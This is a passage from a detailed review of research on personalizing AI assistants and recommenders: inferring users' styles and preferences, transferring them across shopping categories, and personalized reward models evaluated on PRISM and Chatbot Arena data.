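The model's ratings also tended to be too favourable. It overrated employees' preciseness by 1.69 points and their expressiveness by 0.99, and it underrated their verbal aggressiveness by 0.40 and their manipulativeness by 0.47. The average error for preciseness was as large as the average overrating, so the model overrated practically everyone on that trait. This is partly because people polish what they write at work, and partly because a rule in the software required a low rating when the model found no evidence of a behaviour.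 That rule is reasonable for angry outbursts but less so for worries that people keep to themselves.

Employees also pointed out cases in which the model had attributed behavior to personality when it came from the person's job. A project manager talks about risks because the role requires it, and one participant remarked that any teammate put in the same meetings would look just as dominant. A profile with this error would still predict the person's behavior in the next project meeting quite well, but it would fail when transferred to a task in another domain where the role no longer applied.

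Shang and colleagues then tested whether the profiles produced better replies. Each employee read ten hypothetical work situations, filled in with familiar names and projects, and saw three unlabelled replies to each. That made 600 evaluations. The employees ranked the replies and rated how well each matched the way they would communicate.

| Reply | What the model received besides the situation | Ranked first | Average rating (1 to 5) |
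|---|---|---|---|
| Profiled | A style description from the inferred ratings, and excerpts of the employee's behaviour | 42.5% | 3.33 |
| Generic | Nothing | 32.5% | 3.09 |
| Self-report | A style description from the employee's own ratings | 25.0% | 2.95 |

Profiled replies clearly beat self-report replies. Their lead over generic replies was small, just reaching statistical significance in the ratings (p = 0.045) but not in the rankings.

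The experiment cannot show that the inferred profile was better than the employee's own, because only the profiled condition included excerpts of real behaviour. The excerpts alone may explain its advantage. In the self-report condition, which had a description but no excerpts, replies scored slightly lower than with no description at all. The experiment also lacked an other-person control. Everyone worked for the same organization, so a colleague's excerpts might also have made the replies sound more natural.

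Profiled replies won in five of the ten situations, generic replies in four, and self-report replies in one. The profile helped when an employee had to answer a challenge to their approach, plan a project with a manager or give a brief progress update. Generic replies won when the task was light coordination, such as a last-minute change of schedule or a team celebration. Shang and colleagues suggest that neutral wording was good enough in those cases and carried less risk.

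Employees' preferences also differed. Ten leaned towards the profiled replies, four towards the generic ones and two towards the self-report ones, while four had no clear preference. One participant who disliked the profiled replies compared them to a badly moulded mask, which is more uncomfortable than a mask made for nobody. For that person, a slightly wrong profile was worse than none, much as in PRELUDE a single wrong description was worse than no learning.

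### Whether people like text that resembles their own

ASPECT's participants judged messages that an assistant might send in their name, so a good imitation of their style was close to what they wanted. An assistant that writes to Ruth needs to match the style she likes to read, which may differ from the style she writes in. Shang and colleagues raised, but did not test, the case of a discursive writer who wants concise answers.

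Imitation seems to help when the text will carry the user's name. In *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026), 176 people wrote an email without AI, and a proposal and a cover letter with AI suggestions, in varying order. For half of them, the suggestions drew on a short sample of their earlier writing. These people felt more strongly that the finished text was their own, by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, and the share of suggested text in their drafts was five percentage points higher. Style and preference agreed only partly, since AI help had lowered the sense of ownership by 0.85 to 1 point compared with writing alone, and the style sample recovered about half of that. The other half received suggestions based on no sample, so it is unclear how much the effect depended on the sample being the writer's own.

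A study of text that people receive found the opposite. In *The Adaptation Paradox*, Brandt and Wang (2025) had 162 people chat for ten minutes with a companion chatbot that either kept a fixed style or adjusted to the user's writing style after every message. People were more satisfied with the fixed style, by about a third of a standard deviation. They also judged the fixed chatbot to be more adaptive, although a linguistic analysis showed that the other chatbot matched its users' style better over time.

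That gap has at least two possible explanations. People may not want a chatbot that writes like them, or they may dislike one whose style changes from message to message. Brandt and Wang favour the second, but their study design cannot separate the two, because the chatbot that imitated its user was also the less stable one. A chatbot that learned Ruth's style once and kept to it might do better.

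People do not always choose the text closest to their own writing, even when it will appear under their name. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, some writers preferred the AI paragraph, which they could edit, to their own, and 52 percent of these writers said it expressed their opinion better. A system that learned only from their unaided paragraphs would have learned to imitate the version they liked less.

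For *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to produce texts for which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or a letter of apology. Each person wrote some of the texts alone and edited AI drafts for the others. A separate model, trained to recognise authors, measured how similar the texts were in style.

Editing moved the drafts towards the person's own style more than towards other participants' styles. This other-person control is fairly strict, because the texts people wrote alone were for different tasks from the ones they edited. Some personal style therefore carried over from, say, an apology to a set of vows. This included small habits, such as changing "assistance" to "help", British spelling, and even what looked like typing errors.

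The edited texts were still much closer in style to AI writing than to the participants' own. Participants did not seem to mind or notice, and rated the edited texts just as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.24 with the measured similarity. When asked how they would like to write such texts in future, 58 of the 81 chose to edit an AI draft, 20 chose to write alone, and three chose to use the draft unchanged.

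Baumler and colleagues suggest that the correlation may be weak because people overlook traces of AI style, or because the model measures features they don't care about. So an assistant that imitates Ruth's punctuation more closely may make no difference to her. The people who preferred to write alone gave more weight to originality than the others did, but not to style.

### Which emails people want help with

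An assistant could ask people what they want instead of inferring it. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, tested this for deciding when to offer a draft. They described 16 emails to 50 people who handle email at work. The emails varied in urgency, the effort a reply would take, the importance of the sender, and whether the request was routine. In 750 hypothetical choices between two emails, participants picked the one for which they would rather have an AI draft. Afterwards they ranked the four features by importance.

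The effort an email required predicted people's choices best, with a correlation of 0.60 with how strongly they wanted help. Urgency had a correlation of about zero, yet people ranked it first. They mentioned it in 20 percent of the reasons they gave while choosing and in 66 percent of the reflections they wrote afterwards.

Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion of preferences, which is too strong. Effort ranked close behind urgency, with an average rank of 2.18 against 2.06. Urgency's average effect of zero may also hide effects that cancel out. People seemed to want help with urgent emails when the request was routine but not when it was new, although the pattern was not statistically significant.

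The gap still made predictions less accurate. A rule that weighted the features by the stated rankings predicted 57.7 percent of choices correctly, compared with 58.9 percent for equal weights and 61.3 percent for weights based on the choices themselves. The choice-based weights had an advantage because they were tested on the same choices they came from, but a model tested on choices it had not seen did nearly as well, at 60.5 percent.

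All these rules used one set of weights for everybody, so they show that people in general misjudge what drives their choices. They are weaker evidence about whether Ruth's own answers would help predict her choices. Lai and colleagues did compare each person's ranking with that person's choices, and found that the two were almost unrelated among people comfortable with AI and negatively related among those who were not. These individual figures are rough because each person ranked only four features and made only 15 choices.

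An assistant should give more weight to the drafts Ruth accepts than to the settings she ticks, but the benefit is limited. Always giving the more frequent answer would have been right 55.2 percent of the time, and even evidence from the decision in question added only about six percentage points.

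## Product reviews: from one shopping category to another

Most of the email studies relied on simulated users or a few dozen real ones. Online shops have millions of customers, some of whom review novels, headphones and saucepans for years. Each star rating records what a person thought of a product they had chosen, so these reviews are a good way to test whether someone's preferences in one category help predict their preferences in another.

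### Twenty years of cross-domain recommendation

Researchers have published hundreds of papers on cross-domain recommendation since 2005, according to Ferrari Dacrema, Cantador and colleagues in *Design and Evaluation of Cross-domain Recommender Systems*. They usually want to make better recommendations for new customers. If someone has rated fifty books but no films, a film recommender has nothing to work with unless it can learn from the book ratings. Researchers disagree about what counts as a separate domain. Some treat books and films as separate domains, others comedies and thrillers, and others the same films on two websites. Here a domain is a product category, such as Electronics.

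Winoto and Tang (2008), in *If You Like the Devil Wears Prada the Book*, were among the first to study whether people's preferences for related items are correlated across domains. A year later, Li, Yang and Xue, in *Can Movies and Books Collaborate?*, claimed that ratings from a film site could improve recommendations on a book site even if the two sites had no users in common. Their method sorted the film site's users and films into groups and built a table, which they called a codebook, of the average rating each group of users gave each group of films. It then placed the book site's users and books in the groups that best fitted their few known ratings, and used the codebook to fill in the missing ones.

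Cremonesi and Quadrana (2014), in *Cross-domain Recommendations without Overlapping Data*, repeated the procedure with a codebook of random numbers between 3 and 5, and it worked just as well. For book ratings, the average error was 0.522 stars with a standard method, 0.506 with a codebook from a film site and 0.496 with the random one. The improvement came from fitting the groups to the book ratings, which was a better prediction method than the one Li, Yang and Xue had used for comparison. Cremonesi and Quadrana acknowledged that they had not strictly disproved transfer, but transfer was not needed to explain the improvement.

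Many later methods rely on customers who shop in both domains. Some learn a mapping from a person's record in one domain to their record in the other, and some try to separate the preferences that the domains share from those specific to each. More recently, researchers have used language models to link products by their descriptions. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridge the Domains*, give the example of period dramas and historical books, which a language model can connect even if no customer has bought both. (A later section covers written summaries that carry preferences from recommendation into dialogue.)

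Tests of these methods still tend to leave out new customers. *When Semantics Fall Short* (2026) uses three pairs of Amazon categories, such as food and kitchenware, and keeps only people active in both categories of a pair. This is hard to avoid, because a test requires data on what people chose in the target category. But the results then describe established customers, who may differ from the new customers the methods are meant to help.

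### Amazon reviewers in four categories

*MemoryCD* tests the same question on general-purpose language models, which are given a person's reviews as text but not trained on them. It uses Amazon reviews, and its four tasks are based on the three most recent items in each person's record.

| Task | What the model receives besides the person's past reviews | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the star rating | The product's description | Average error in stars |
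| Rank several products | The products' descriptions | NDCG, from 0 to 1 |
| Write the review's title | The product, the real star rating and the full review | Word overlap with the real title |
| Write the full review | The product and the real star rating | Word overlap with the real review |

NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain) is higher when the right product is ranked nearer the top. The version reported below counts only the first three places. If there is one right product, the score is 1 when it is ranked first, 0.63 when second, 0.5 when third and 0 when lower. The two writing tasks are weaker tests of whether a model has learned someone's preferences, because the prompt already includes the person's star rating. They mostly test whether the model can imitate a reviewer whose rating it has been given.

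OpenAI's GPT-5 generally did best at predicting ratings and rankings, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at writing titles and reviews. The third model in the main comparisons was Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. All three models date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones.

In the same-category setting, the past reviews and the target product come from the same category. In the cross-category setting, the target is always in Home and Kitchen, and the past reviews come from Books, Electronics, Personal Care or all three. This setting has 323 people who were active in all four categories.

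Electronics reviews helped most, reducing GPT-5's average rating error from 0.43 stars to 0.30 and Claude 4 Sonnet's from 0.9 to 0.55. Book reviews by the same people left many scores close to where they were with no reviews. *MemoryCD* attributes the difference to what the categories have in common, because brand, durability and function matter for both a speaker and a toaster, but not for a novel.

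Books may also be a poor source because past book reviews seem to reveal little about which book a person will choose next, let alone which product in another category. In the same-category setting, GPT-5 had at least 1,000 past reviews from each book reviewer, yet its ranking score for books was only 0.177, compared with 0.604 for electronics and 0.610 for home and kitchen goods. However, the lists of books may have been harder to rank.

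Combining all three sources gave GPT-5 its best ranking score, well above its score with no reviews. Its error in predicting ratings, however, was lower with Electronics reviews alone (0.30) than with all three sources (0.35), so the additional reviews seem to have interfered with its predictions. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the two errors were nearly equal (0.55 with Electronics alone and 0.57 with all three).

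These results don't give a valid retained share, because the same-category and cross-category settings involve different sets of people. GPT-5's same-category error in Home and Kitchen was 0.26, which would give a retained share of (0.43 − 0.30) / (0.43 − 0.26), or about 76 percent. But the same-category figure comes from 110 people with more than 500 Home and Kitchen reviews each, while the cross-category figures come from the 323 people active in all four categories, who had to meet a lower threshold. The first group may be easier to predict for reasons unrelated to the source of the evidence. A valid calculation would need both scores for the same people and products.

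### Different ways of remembering the reviews

The longest histories ran to hundreds of thousands of words or parts of words, so *MemoryCD* also compared systems that select or condense the reviews before passing them to the model. These are GPT-5's results with reviews from the other three categories.

| System | What the model receives | Rating error (lower is better) | Ranking score (higher is better) |
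|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Everything | 0.354 | 0.299 |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts and preferences | 0.367 | 0.284 |
| LoCoMo | The past reviews most relevant to the task | 0.348 | 0.355 |
| ReadAgent | Short summaries, with details looked up when needed | 0.408 | 0.304 |
| MemoryBank | A regularly updated profile | 0.326 | 0.319 |
| A-Mem | Notes linked to one another by topic | 0.316 | 0.239 |

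A-Mem had the lowest rating error but the worst ranking score, so no system was best on every measure. Its rating error was still slightly higher than the 0.30 that GPT-5 achieved with only the Electronics reviews, so choosing the right category worked at least as well as any way of organizing all three. *MemoryCD* ran each test only once, so the smaller differences in the table are unreliable.

LoCoMo improved GPT-5's ranking score much more within the same category, from 0.610 to 0.889, than across categories, from 0.299 to 0.355. This is probably because a search for similar items finds less useful information in other categories.

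### Taste or generosity?

A fall in rating error does not prove that a model has learned someone's taste. It may have learned only that the person gives high ratings. Suppose that Omar and Lena both like quiet appliances, but Lena averages 4.5 stars and Omar averages 2.5. Each has rated a quiet kettle and a noisy blender, and three models try to predict the ratings:

| | Lena, kettle | Lena, blender | Omar, kettle | Omar, blender | Average error |
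|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real rating | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | |
| Same guess for everyone | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Each person's average | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Their taste, but not their averages | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1.0 |

The second model halves the error without using any information about either person's taste, and it can't recommend one appliance over the other. The third model would recommend the right appliance to both people, but its error is no lower than that of the model with no information. Both people rated the kettle higher, so it may be a better product, in which case a model could predict their preference from the kettle's average rating among other customers.

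*Can Large Language Models Understand Preferences in Personalized Recommendation?* sampled 1,000 Amazon ratings of books, clothing, kitchenware and electronics. Simple averages of a person's past ratings or of the product's ratings predicted the sampled ratings about as well as, or better than, existing methods based on language models.

The paper therefore introduced a benchmark, PerRecBench, that removes both influences. It subtracts each person's average rating, so 4 stars counts as +1.5 for Omar and −0.5 for Lena. It then compares people who bought the same product at around the same time, so the product's quality is the same for all of them. The model must rank two, three or four such buyers by how much they liked the product relative to their own averages. Every buyer has more than 20 earlier ratings, and the buyers' relative ratings differ by more than 0.6 stars. The score is Kendall's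 tau, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, −1 for a reversed one and about 0 for random guessing.

Nineteen models, all released in 2024, performed poorly, with average scores between 0.02 and 0.18. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, and GPT-4o scored 0.15. With only two buyers to compare, the models averaged 0.20, equivalent to choosing the right one about 60 percent of the time. With three or four buyers, they averaged between 0.05 and 0.06. Larger models usually scored higher. Training two small models on the task raised their scores from 0.04 and 0.07 to 0.13.

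A model's rating error also correlated only weakly with its PerRecBench score across different prompts and amounts of history. One published method with a moderate rating error did worse than random guessing at ranking buyers. The two measures should have agreed if rating error mostly reflected how well the models understood personal taste.

One case from the benchmark shows how hard the task can be even within a narrow category. A customer whose ratings averaged 3.9 stars had given an electric coffee percolator 2 stars. Five models then predicted the customer's rating of a pod coffee machine. One predicted 2 stars, one predicted 3 and three predicted 4. The customer gave it 5. The percolator may have been faulty, or the customer may have disliked percolators and wanted something quicker, but the models could not determine the reason from the star rating alone.

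PerRecBench does not measure transfer directly, since it mixes past purchases from the same category with those from others. It also gave the models little information about each user, by default only a written profile and the four past purchases most relevant to the product. The profile raised the average score of GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, from 0.11 to 0.15. Newer models with complete purchase histories might do better. But the tested models learned so little about users' tastes from the evidence they had that they would have had little to transfer to another category.

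The text of a review may contain more information than its star rating. *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews* (2025) found that adding a person's own reviews of particular products improved predictions for eight language models, more than a general description of the person's preferences did. This suggests that the specific details are useful. But a review also shows how strictly its writer rates products, so the improvement may not come entirely from information about their taste.

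### What explains the Electronics result

*MemoryCD* does not compare its models with a person's average rating or include an other-person control. Without these comparisons, the fall in rating error is hard to interpret, especially for Claude 4 Sonnet, whose error of 0.9 with no reviews was very high. If 70 of 100 ratings are five stars, 20 are four and 10 are three, a model that always guesses 4 has an average error of 0.80, and one that always guesses 5 has an average error of 0.40. Any evidence that led the model to guess 5 more often would therefore look like a large benefit from personalization.

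However, a reviewer's general generosity does not explain the results well. The same people wrote the book and electronics reviews, so if the models had learned only who was generous, the book reviews should have helped almost as much, unless people's generosity varies between categories.

How people use star ratings may well vary by product category. They might give a speaker or a toaster five stars if it works and one if it breaks, but save five stars for the novels they love. Electronics reviews would then show the model how people in general rate household goods, and a stranger's would show much the same thing. A control could test this by giving the model electronics reviews from someone else with a similar average rating. If the error stayed at 0.30, the reviewer's own taste would have contributed nothing.

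The ranking results are better evidence of transfer because they don't depend on rating habits. With reviews from the other three categories, GPT-5 ranked home and kitchen products better than it did without them. But the wrong answers in such tests are often products the person never reviewed, as *Can Large Language Models Understand Preferences in Personalized Recommendation?* points out, and nobody knows whether the person would have disliked them or had just never seen them. A good score may also reflect interest in a topic more than taste. For example, someone with a new baby monitor probably needs other things for a nursery, whatever brands they prefer.

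The studies also don't show how much better the predictions could get. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) notes that people are measurably inconsistent when they rate the same items twice, but *MemoryCD* does not use repeat ratings to estimate how much this limits accuracy. Part of GPT-5's remaining error of 0.30 may therefore be noise in the ratings.

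### When evidence from another category does harm

Evidence from another category can also make predictions worse. Researchers call this negative transfer, and it means the retained share is below zero. *Causality Enhancement for Cross-Domain Recommendation* (2025) still found signs of it in some methods on data from Amazon and Douban, a Chinese site where people review books, films and music. Cross-domain methods improved recommendations less on Amazon than on Douban, possibly because fewer of the Amazon customers shopped in both categories.

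Preferences can change even between neighbouring products. Kang and Lee (2026), in *Multi-TAP*, divided the products in each category into thirds by price and checked whether customers who bought expensive items in one category also did so in another. Within Electronics, as few as about 31 percent did for some pairs of categories, such as car electronics and GPS devices. If the three price groups were equal in size, about a third would do so by chance. Customers who bought cheap items were often even less consistent. Ruth may therefore be thrifty when she buys headphones but not when she buys a camera, although thrift seems like a preference that should apply everywhere.

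Kang and Lee designed their method, Multi-TAP, to pass on only what is relevant to the target category. If a shop wanted to use Ruth's Home purchases to recommend electronics, it would work as follows:

1. For each type of product, the system labels Ruth low, medium or high on price, on the average rating and popularity of what she buys, and on how often she buys it. It also labels how widely she shops.
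2. A language model, GPT-4o, turns the labels and her recent purchases into five short descriptions, such as one of her attitude to price. The system does this separately for Home and for Electronics.
3. The system converts the descriptions into vectors and combines them into one profile for each of the two domains.
4. It makes a copy of the Electronics profile, which Kang and Lee call a doppelganger, and uses the copy to search the Home profile for matching information. The copy takes in what matches.
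5. During training, the system moves Ruth's Electronics profile closer to her own doppelganger and away from those of other customers. It then combines the profile with patterns in what customers bought to rank the products.

The target profile thus determines what transfers from the other domain. But the selection may be coarser than this description suggests, because the published equation multiplies the whole source profile by a single weight.

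Kang and Lee trained the method on Amazon purchase data from before 2019 and tested it on later data. The table shows the percentage of customers for whom at least one of the top five recommendations was correct. The percentages are low because each system had to choose from tens of thousands of products. LightGCN is a standard recommender that uses only the target domain.

| From → to | LightGCN, target domain only | Five earlier cross-domain methods | Multi-TAP |
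|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics → Home | 1.77 | 1.69 to 3.06 | 3.23 |
| Home → Electronics | 2.21 | 1.55 to 1.79 | 2.44 |
| Sports → Clothing | 1.66 | 1.71 to 3.36 | 4.09 |
| Clothing → Sports | 2.20 | 1.37 to 2.25 | 2.08 |
| Home → Toys | 0.96 | 0.91 to 1.35 | 1.56 |
| Toys → Home | 1.75 | 1.55 to 2.98 | 3.11 |

For electronics, all five earlier methods did worse with Home purchases added than LightGCN did without them. Some of that gap may come from differences between the algorithms rather than the added data, although one of the five was based on LightGCN and reached only 1.57 percent. When electronics purchases were added for Home instead, four of the five methods beat LightGCN, so a category can be a useful source for another without benefiting in return.

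Multi-TAP did best in five of the six cases, but the size of its lead depends on which method it is compared with. Kang and Lee report an improvement of up to 36.3 percent, its lead over the best earlier cross-domain method when recommending electronics. Its lead over LightGCN, which ignored the Home purchases, was about 10 percent, and its own results varied by more than that from run to run. For sports goods, it did slightly worse than LightGCN. Giving more weight to the transfer step in training generally improved the results, which suggests that the other domain helped. Kang and Lee did not test whether another customer's purchases would have helped as much.

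Multi-TAP also needs some purchases in the target domain, because the doppelganger starts as a copy of the target profile and a customer with no purchases there would have no profile to copy. When Kang and Lee limited a tenth of the customers to fewer than five purchases in that domain, Multi-TAP found a correct product slightly more often than the best earlier method in two of four cases and slightly less often in the other two.

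## Ratings of chatbot answers: from one topic to another

When people rate chatbot answers, each person judges several answers to the same prompt, whereas purchase records don't show how a shopper would have rated a product they didn't buy. A per-user preference dataset stores many of these chatbot ratings under each person's ID. If the prompts cover several topics, the dataset can show whether someone who likes blunt answers about politics also likes them about cooking.

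### What PRISM contains

According to *PEARL* (2026), PRISM is the only public dataset in which each user rated several answers to the same prompt on a numerical scale and also completed a survey about their preferences. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues introduced it in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). In late 2023 they surveyed 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, about themselves and about how an AI model should behave. They then asked each person to hold six conversations with chatbots: two about anything, two about something that reflected the person's values, and two about something controversial in their community.

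Participants in PRISM wrote their own opening prompts and saw up to four answers, each from a different model. They rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100 that participants couldn't see. The conversation then continued with the top-rated model, which gave two answers to each new message. PRISM contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers from 21 models. The models were instructed to stay within 50 words, so the dataset contains little evidence about who likes long answers.

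Researchers can use these data to check whether a person's ratings in values conversations help predict their ratings in controversial ones. But two conversations of each type are too few to separate a lasting preference from a passing one. Participants also chose their own topics, so a low score may come from a strict rater, a difficult topic or a bad answer. *Drift* (2025) notes that each person contributed at most 50 instances, too few to build a reliable reference model of an individual. Community Alignment, a newer dataset, has a median of 26 conversations per person, compared with PRISM's six. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that it also has 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged.

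Response habits affect these ratings too. The average ratings of 1,395 PRISM users had a standard deviation of 11.5 points. *PEARL* treats this spread as disagreement between users, but it may partly reflect some users rating more generously than others. Comparing a user's ratings of two answers to the same prompt removes most of this problem, because a generous user scores both answers higher.

### A shared score and a personal adjustment

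A reward model gives each answer a score that is higher if people are likely to prefer it, and developers use these scores to train chatbots. A personalised reward model adjusts the score for each user. The version in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, by Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), keeps the shared and personal parts separate. For a new user such as Ruth, it works as follows:

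1. A language model converts each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, or features.
2. The reward model learns from many people's comparisons how much weight each feature should have. These weights give every answer a shared score, s.
3. It learns from Ruth's own comparisons how her weights differ, which gives a personal adjustment, d. A penalty keeps the adjustment small unless her choices clearly support it.
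4. For a new prompt, it adds s and d for each answer and converts the difference between the totals into a probability.

The last step uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

P(Ruth prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−D)), where D = [s(A) + d(A)] − [s(B) + d(B)]

Suppose Ruth asks how to descale a kettle, and the only features are detail and warmth. Answer A scores 0.9 for detail and 0.4 for warmth, while answer B scores 0.2 and 0.6. If the shared weights are 2 for detail and 1 for warmth, then s(A) is 2.2 and s(B) is 1.0. The difference of 1.2 gives a 77 percent probability that a typical user would prefer A.

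But Ruth has picked the less detailed answer in most of her earlier comparisons, so the model lowers her weight on detail by 3. This makes d(A) −2.7 and d(B) −0.6. The totals are now −0.5 for A and 0.4 for B, so D is −0.9 and the predicted probability that Ruth prefers A falls to 29 percent.

The formula assumes that Ruth's preference transfers between topics, so the model would subtract 3 when she asked about her pension even if all her earlier comparisons were about housework. *EXACT* (2026) analyses what happens when a person's preferences differ by topic. A model that pools all the evidence learns the person's average preference, which remains wrong for some topics however much data it has. If Ruth's true adjustment is −3 for housework and +1 for pensions, and she asks about both equally often, the pooled estimate of −1 is wrong for both. Retrieving evidence from similar prompts can fix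 this, but only if she has already rated answers on the topic.

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found a similar trade-off in synthetic data. A model could infer a useful profile from 16 to 32 choices and apply it to many prompts, but criteria written for each prompt predicted preferences better.

### Disagreement and the amount of data

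*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods on three datasets. P-SOUPS has six synthetic users with opposing preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. Personal-LLM uses eight existing reward models as its users. Only TL;DR has human choices, from five annotators who compared summaries of Reddit posts. The table gives the accuracy of three of the methods when trained on the smallest and largest training sets.

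| Dataset | Pairs with any disagreement | Training samples | One model for everyone | Separate model per user | Shared model with a user-specific part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 100% | 1,000 | 50% | 74% | 55% |
| P-SOUPS | 100% | 50,000 | 49% | 80% | 86% |
| Personal-LLM | 87% | 1,000 | 68% | 74% | 74% |
| Personal-LLM | 87% | 100,000 | 74% | 86% | 88% |
| TL;DR | 49% | 1,000 | 59% | 56% | 57% |
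| TL;DR | 49% | 35,000 | 64% | 62% | 68% |

With the most data, adding a user-specific part improved accuracy by 37 points on P-SOUPS, where opposing preferences cancel out in a single model. The gain was 14 points on Personal-LLM and 4 on TL;DR. With 1,000 samples from TL;DR, all three methods were less accurate than an existing reward model that was not trained on these annotators, which reached 65 percent.

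Personalization mattered most for users with unusual preferences. One Personal-LLM user agreed with the majority only 33 percent of the time. A single model for everyone predicted this user's choices with 35 percent accuracy, while a separate model for this user reached 71 percent. The shared model with a user-specific part reached 57 percent, so learning from other users seems to have moved its predictions closer to the majority's choices.

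Another method trains a model to adapt from a few examples. With 30 comparisons from a new Personal-LLM user, it reached 83 percent, compared with 74 percent for the single model. Real people would probably have to provide more comparisons, because these simulated users never contradict themselves.

Dong and colleagues also warn of a "personalization tax" on safety and general ability. They measured it with RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer safe, well-reasoned and helpful answers. After training on individual P-SOUPS users, accuracy fell from 92 to 82 percent on safety, from 84 to 77 percent on reasoning and from 96 to 76 percent on ordinary chat. Training on TL;DR annotators had almost no effect. But the single model trained on everyone's P-SOUPS data did worse than the individual ones, scoring 70 percent on safety and 58 percent on reasoning. The losses therefore seem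 to come from training on the P-SOUPS data, and fitting users separately reduced them.

### Personal adjustments for real users

Eldagla and colleagues tested their method on PRISM and on 200 people from Community Alignment, who had a median of 225 comparisons each. On Community Alignment, removing every personal adjustment changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The shared score alone predicted the choices of 60 new users with 66.6 percent accuracy. Adding an adjustment learned from five of a new user's comparisons lowered accuracy to 65.4 percent, and one learned from 50 comparisons lowered it to 66.1 percent. On both datasets, a different user's scores predicted a person's choices about as well as the person's own scores did.

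To check that the method could detect personal preferences, Eldagla and colleagues added an artificial one to the PRISM data by dividing users into two groups with opposite tastes. Accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent with 15 comparisons per user. The method would therefore have found strong, simple differences between people, but it may have missed weaker ones or ones that its features did not capture.

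They also found an error in the published code for LoRe, an earlier personalization method. The code formatted preferred answers as plain text and rejected answers as lists in brackets, so a model could identify the preferred answer without learning anything about the user. Correcting this and a smaller formatting error reduced accuracy from about 98 to 59 percent.

### A separate ranking of models for each user

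People who want different things from a chatbot may also prefer different chatbots. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) studied this in *Personalized Benchmarking*, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. They ranked 20 models separately for each of 115 users who had voted at least 25 times, and compared each ranking with the one based on everyone's votes.

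The average correlation was 0.43 using Elo ratings, a system from chess that updates the scores after every vote. It was only 0.04 using the Bradley-Terry model, which fits all of a user's votes together. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the pooled ranking is misleading for most users.

Noise could explain much of this result. A user with 59 votes, about the average, would see each of the 20 models only about six times. If rankings from two separate sets of a user's votes correlated at 0.20, that user's ranking could correlate with the pooled ranking at no more than about 0.45, as in the restaurant example, even if the user truly agreed with it. Gârbacea and colleagues did not report how closely rankings from separate sets of the same user's votes matched, but the two methods produced very different results from the same votes, which suggests that the rankings were unstable.

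Many votes may also carry little information about personal taste. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) kept only users with at least five comparisons, only prompts that seemed open to personal taste, and only comparisons on which five AI judges disagreed. This left 131 of Chatbot Arena's 13,383 users.

The topics of a user's prompts and their writing style helped predict their ranking of chatbots. Compared with giving everyone the average ratings, a model using both reduced the error by 35 percent for Elo ratings and 12 percent for Bradley-Terry ratings. But Gârbacea and colleagues tested the model on only 18 users, the same ones they had used to choose its design. The result also does not show that a ranking transfers between topics. If Ruth mostly asks for help with spreadsheets, her favourite chatbot may just be the best one for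 spreadsheets.

### Random prompts and held-out topics

Most studies train a model on some of a person's prompts and test it on others held out at random. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), for example, tests on new prompts and new users but does not separate the prompts by topic. With a random split, the same topics can appear in both training and testing, so a model that has only learned about those topics can seem to have learned about the person.

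Suppose Ruth and Omar have identical tastes. Both prefer the more cautious answer 80 percent of the time on medical questions and the more opinionated answer 80 percent of the time on films. Ruth asks about medicine in 90 percent of her prompts, and Omar asks about films in 90 percent of his. A reward model that takes caution but not topic as an input learns that Ruth likes caution and Omar dislikes it.

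| Test on Ruth's choices | Correct |
|---|---|
| Shared score, random prompts | 50% |
| Ruth's adjustment, random prompts | 74% |
| Omar's adjustment, random prompts | 26% |
| Adjustment from another person who mostly asks about medicine, random prompts | 74% |
| Ruth's adjustment, film prompts only | 20% |

The model appears to gain 24 points from information about Ruth, and the other-person control seems to confirm the gain, although Ruth and Omar don't differ at all. A control matched for topic reveals the mistake, as does a test that holds out every prompt on one topic.

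The news-sorting experiment by Romanova and colleagues shows a similar pattern in real data. When the new article's category appeared in the user's history, the model was 9.7 points more accurate with the history than with it blanked out. When the category was absent, the history lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. Interviews about policy opinions also show a similar pattern.

Tests that hold out whole domains are less common. *PersRM-R1* (2025) tests a reward model on genres and authors absent from its training data, but its standard test set has only five authors, two of whom wrote in several genres. Wang and colleagues report that their method outperformed its competitors in all five held-out domains, but they gave each method five examples to adapt from, so the scores also reflect how quickly each one learns.

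Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test with many real chatbot users in *PRISM-X*. They brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years to chat with four models without knowing which was which. The first was an unmodified Llama model from Meta. The second was the same model trained on everyone's PRISM ratings, and the third also had a small set of learned numbers for each participant. The fourth received a written description of the participant in its prompt. Three of the four conversations repeated the types used in PRISM, and the last was a new type, about emotional wellbeing.

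| Model | Chosen after the first answer |
|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings, with a personal part | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% |
| Unmodified | 22.0% |
| Written description in the prompt | 17.7% |

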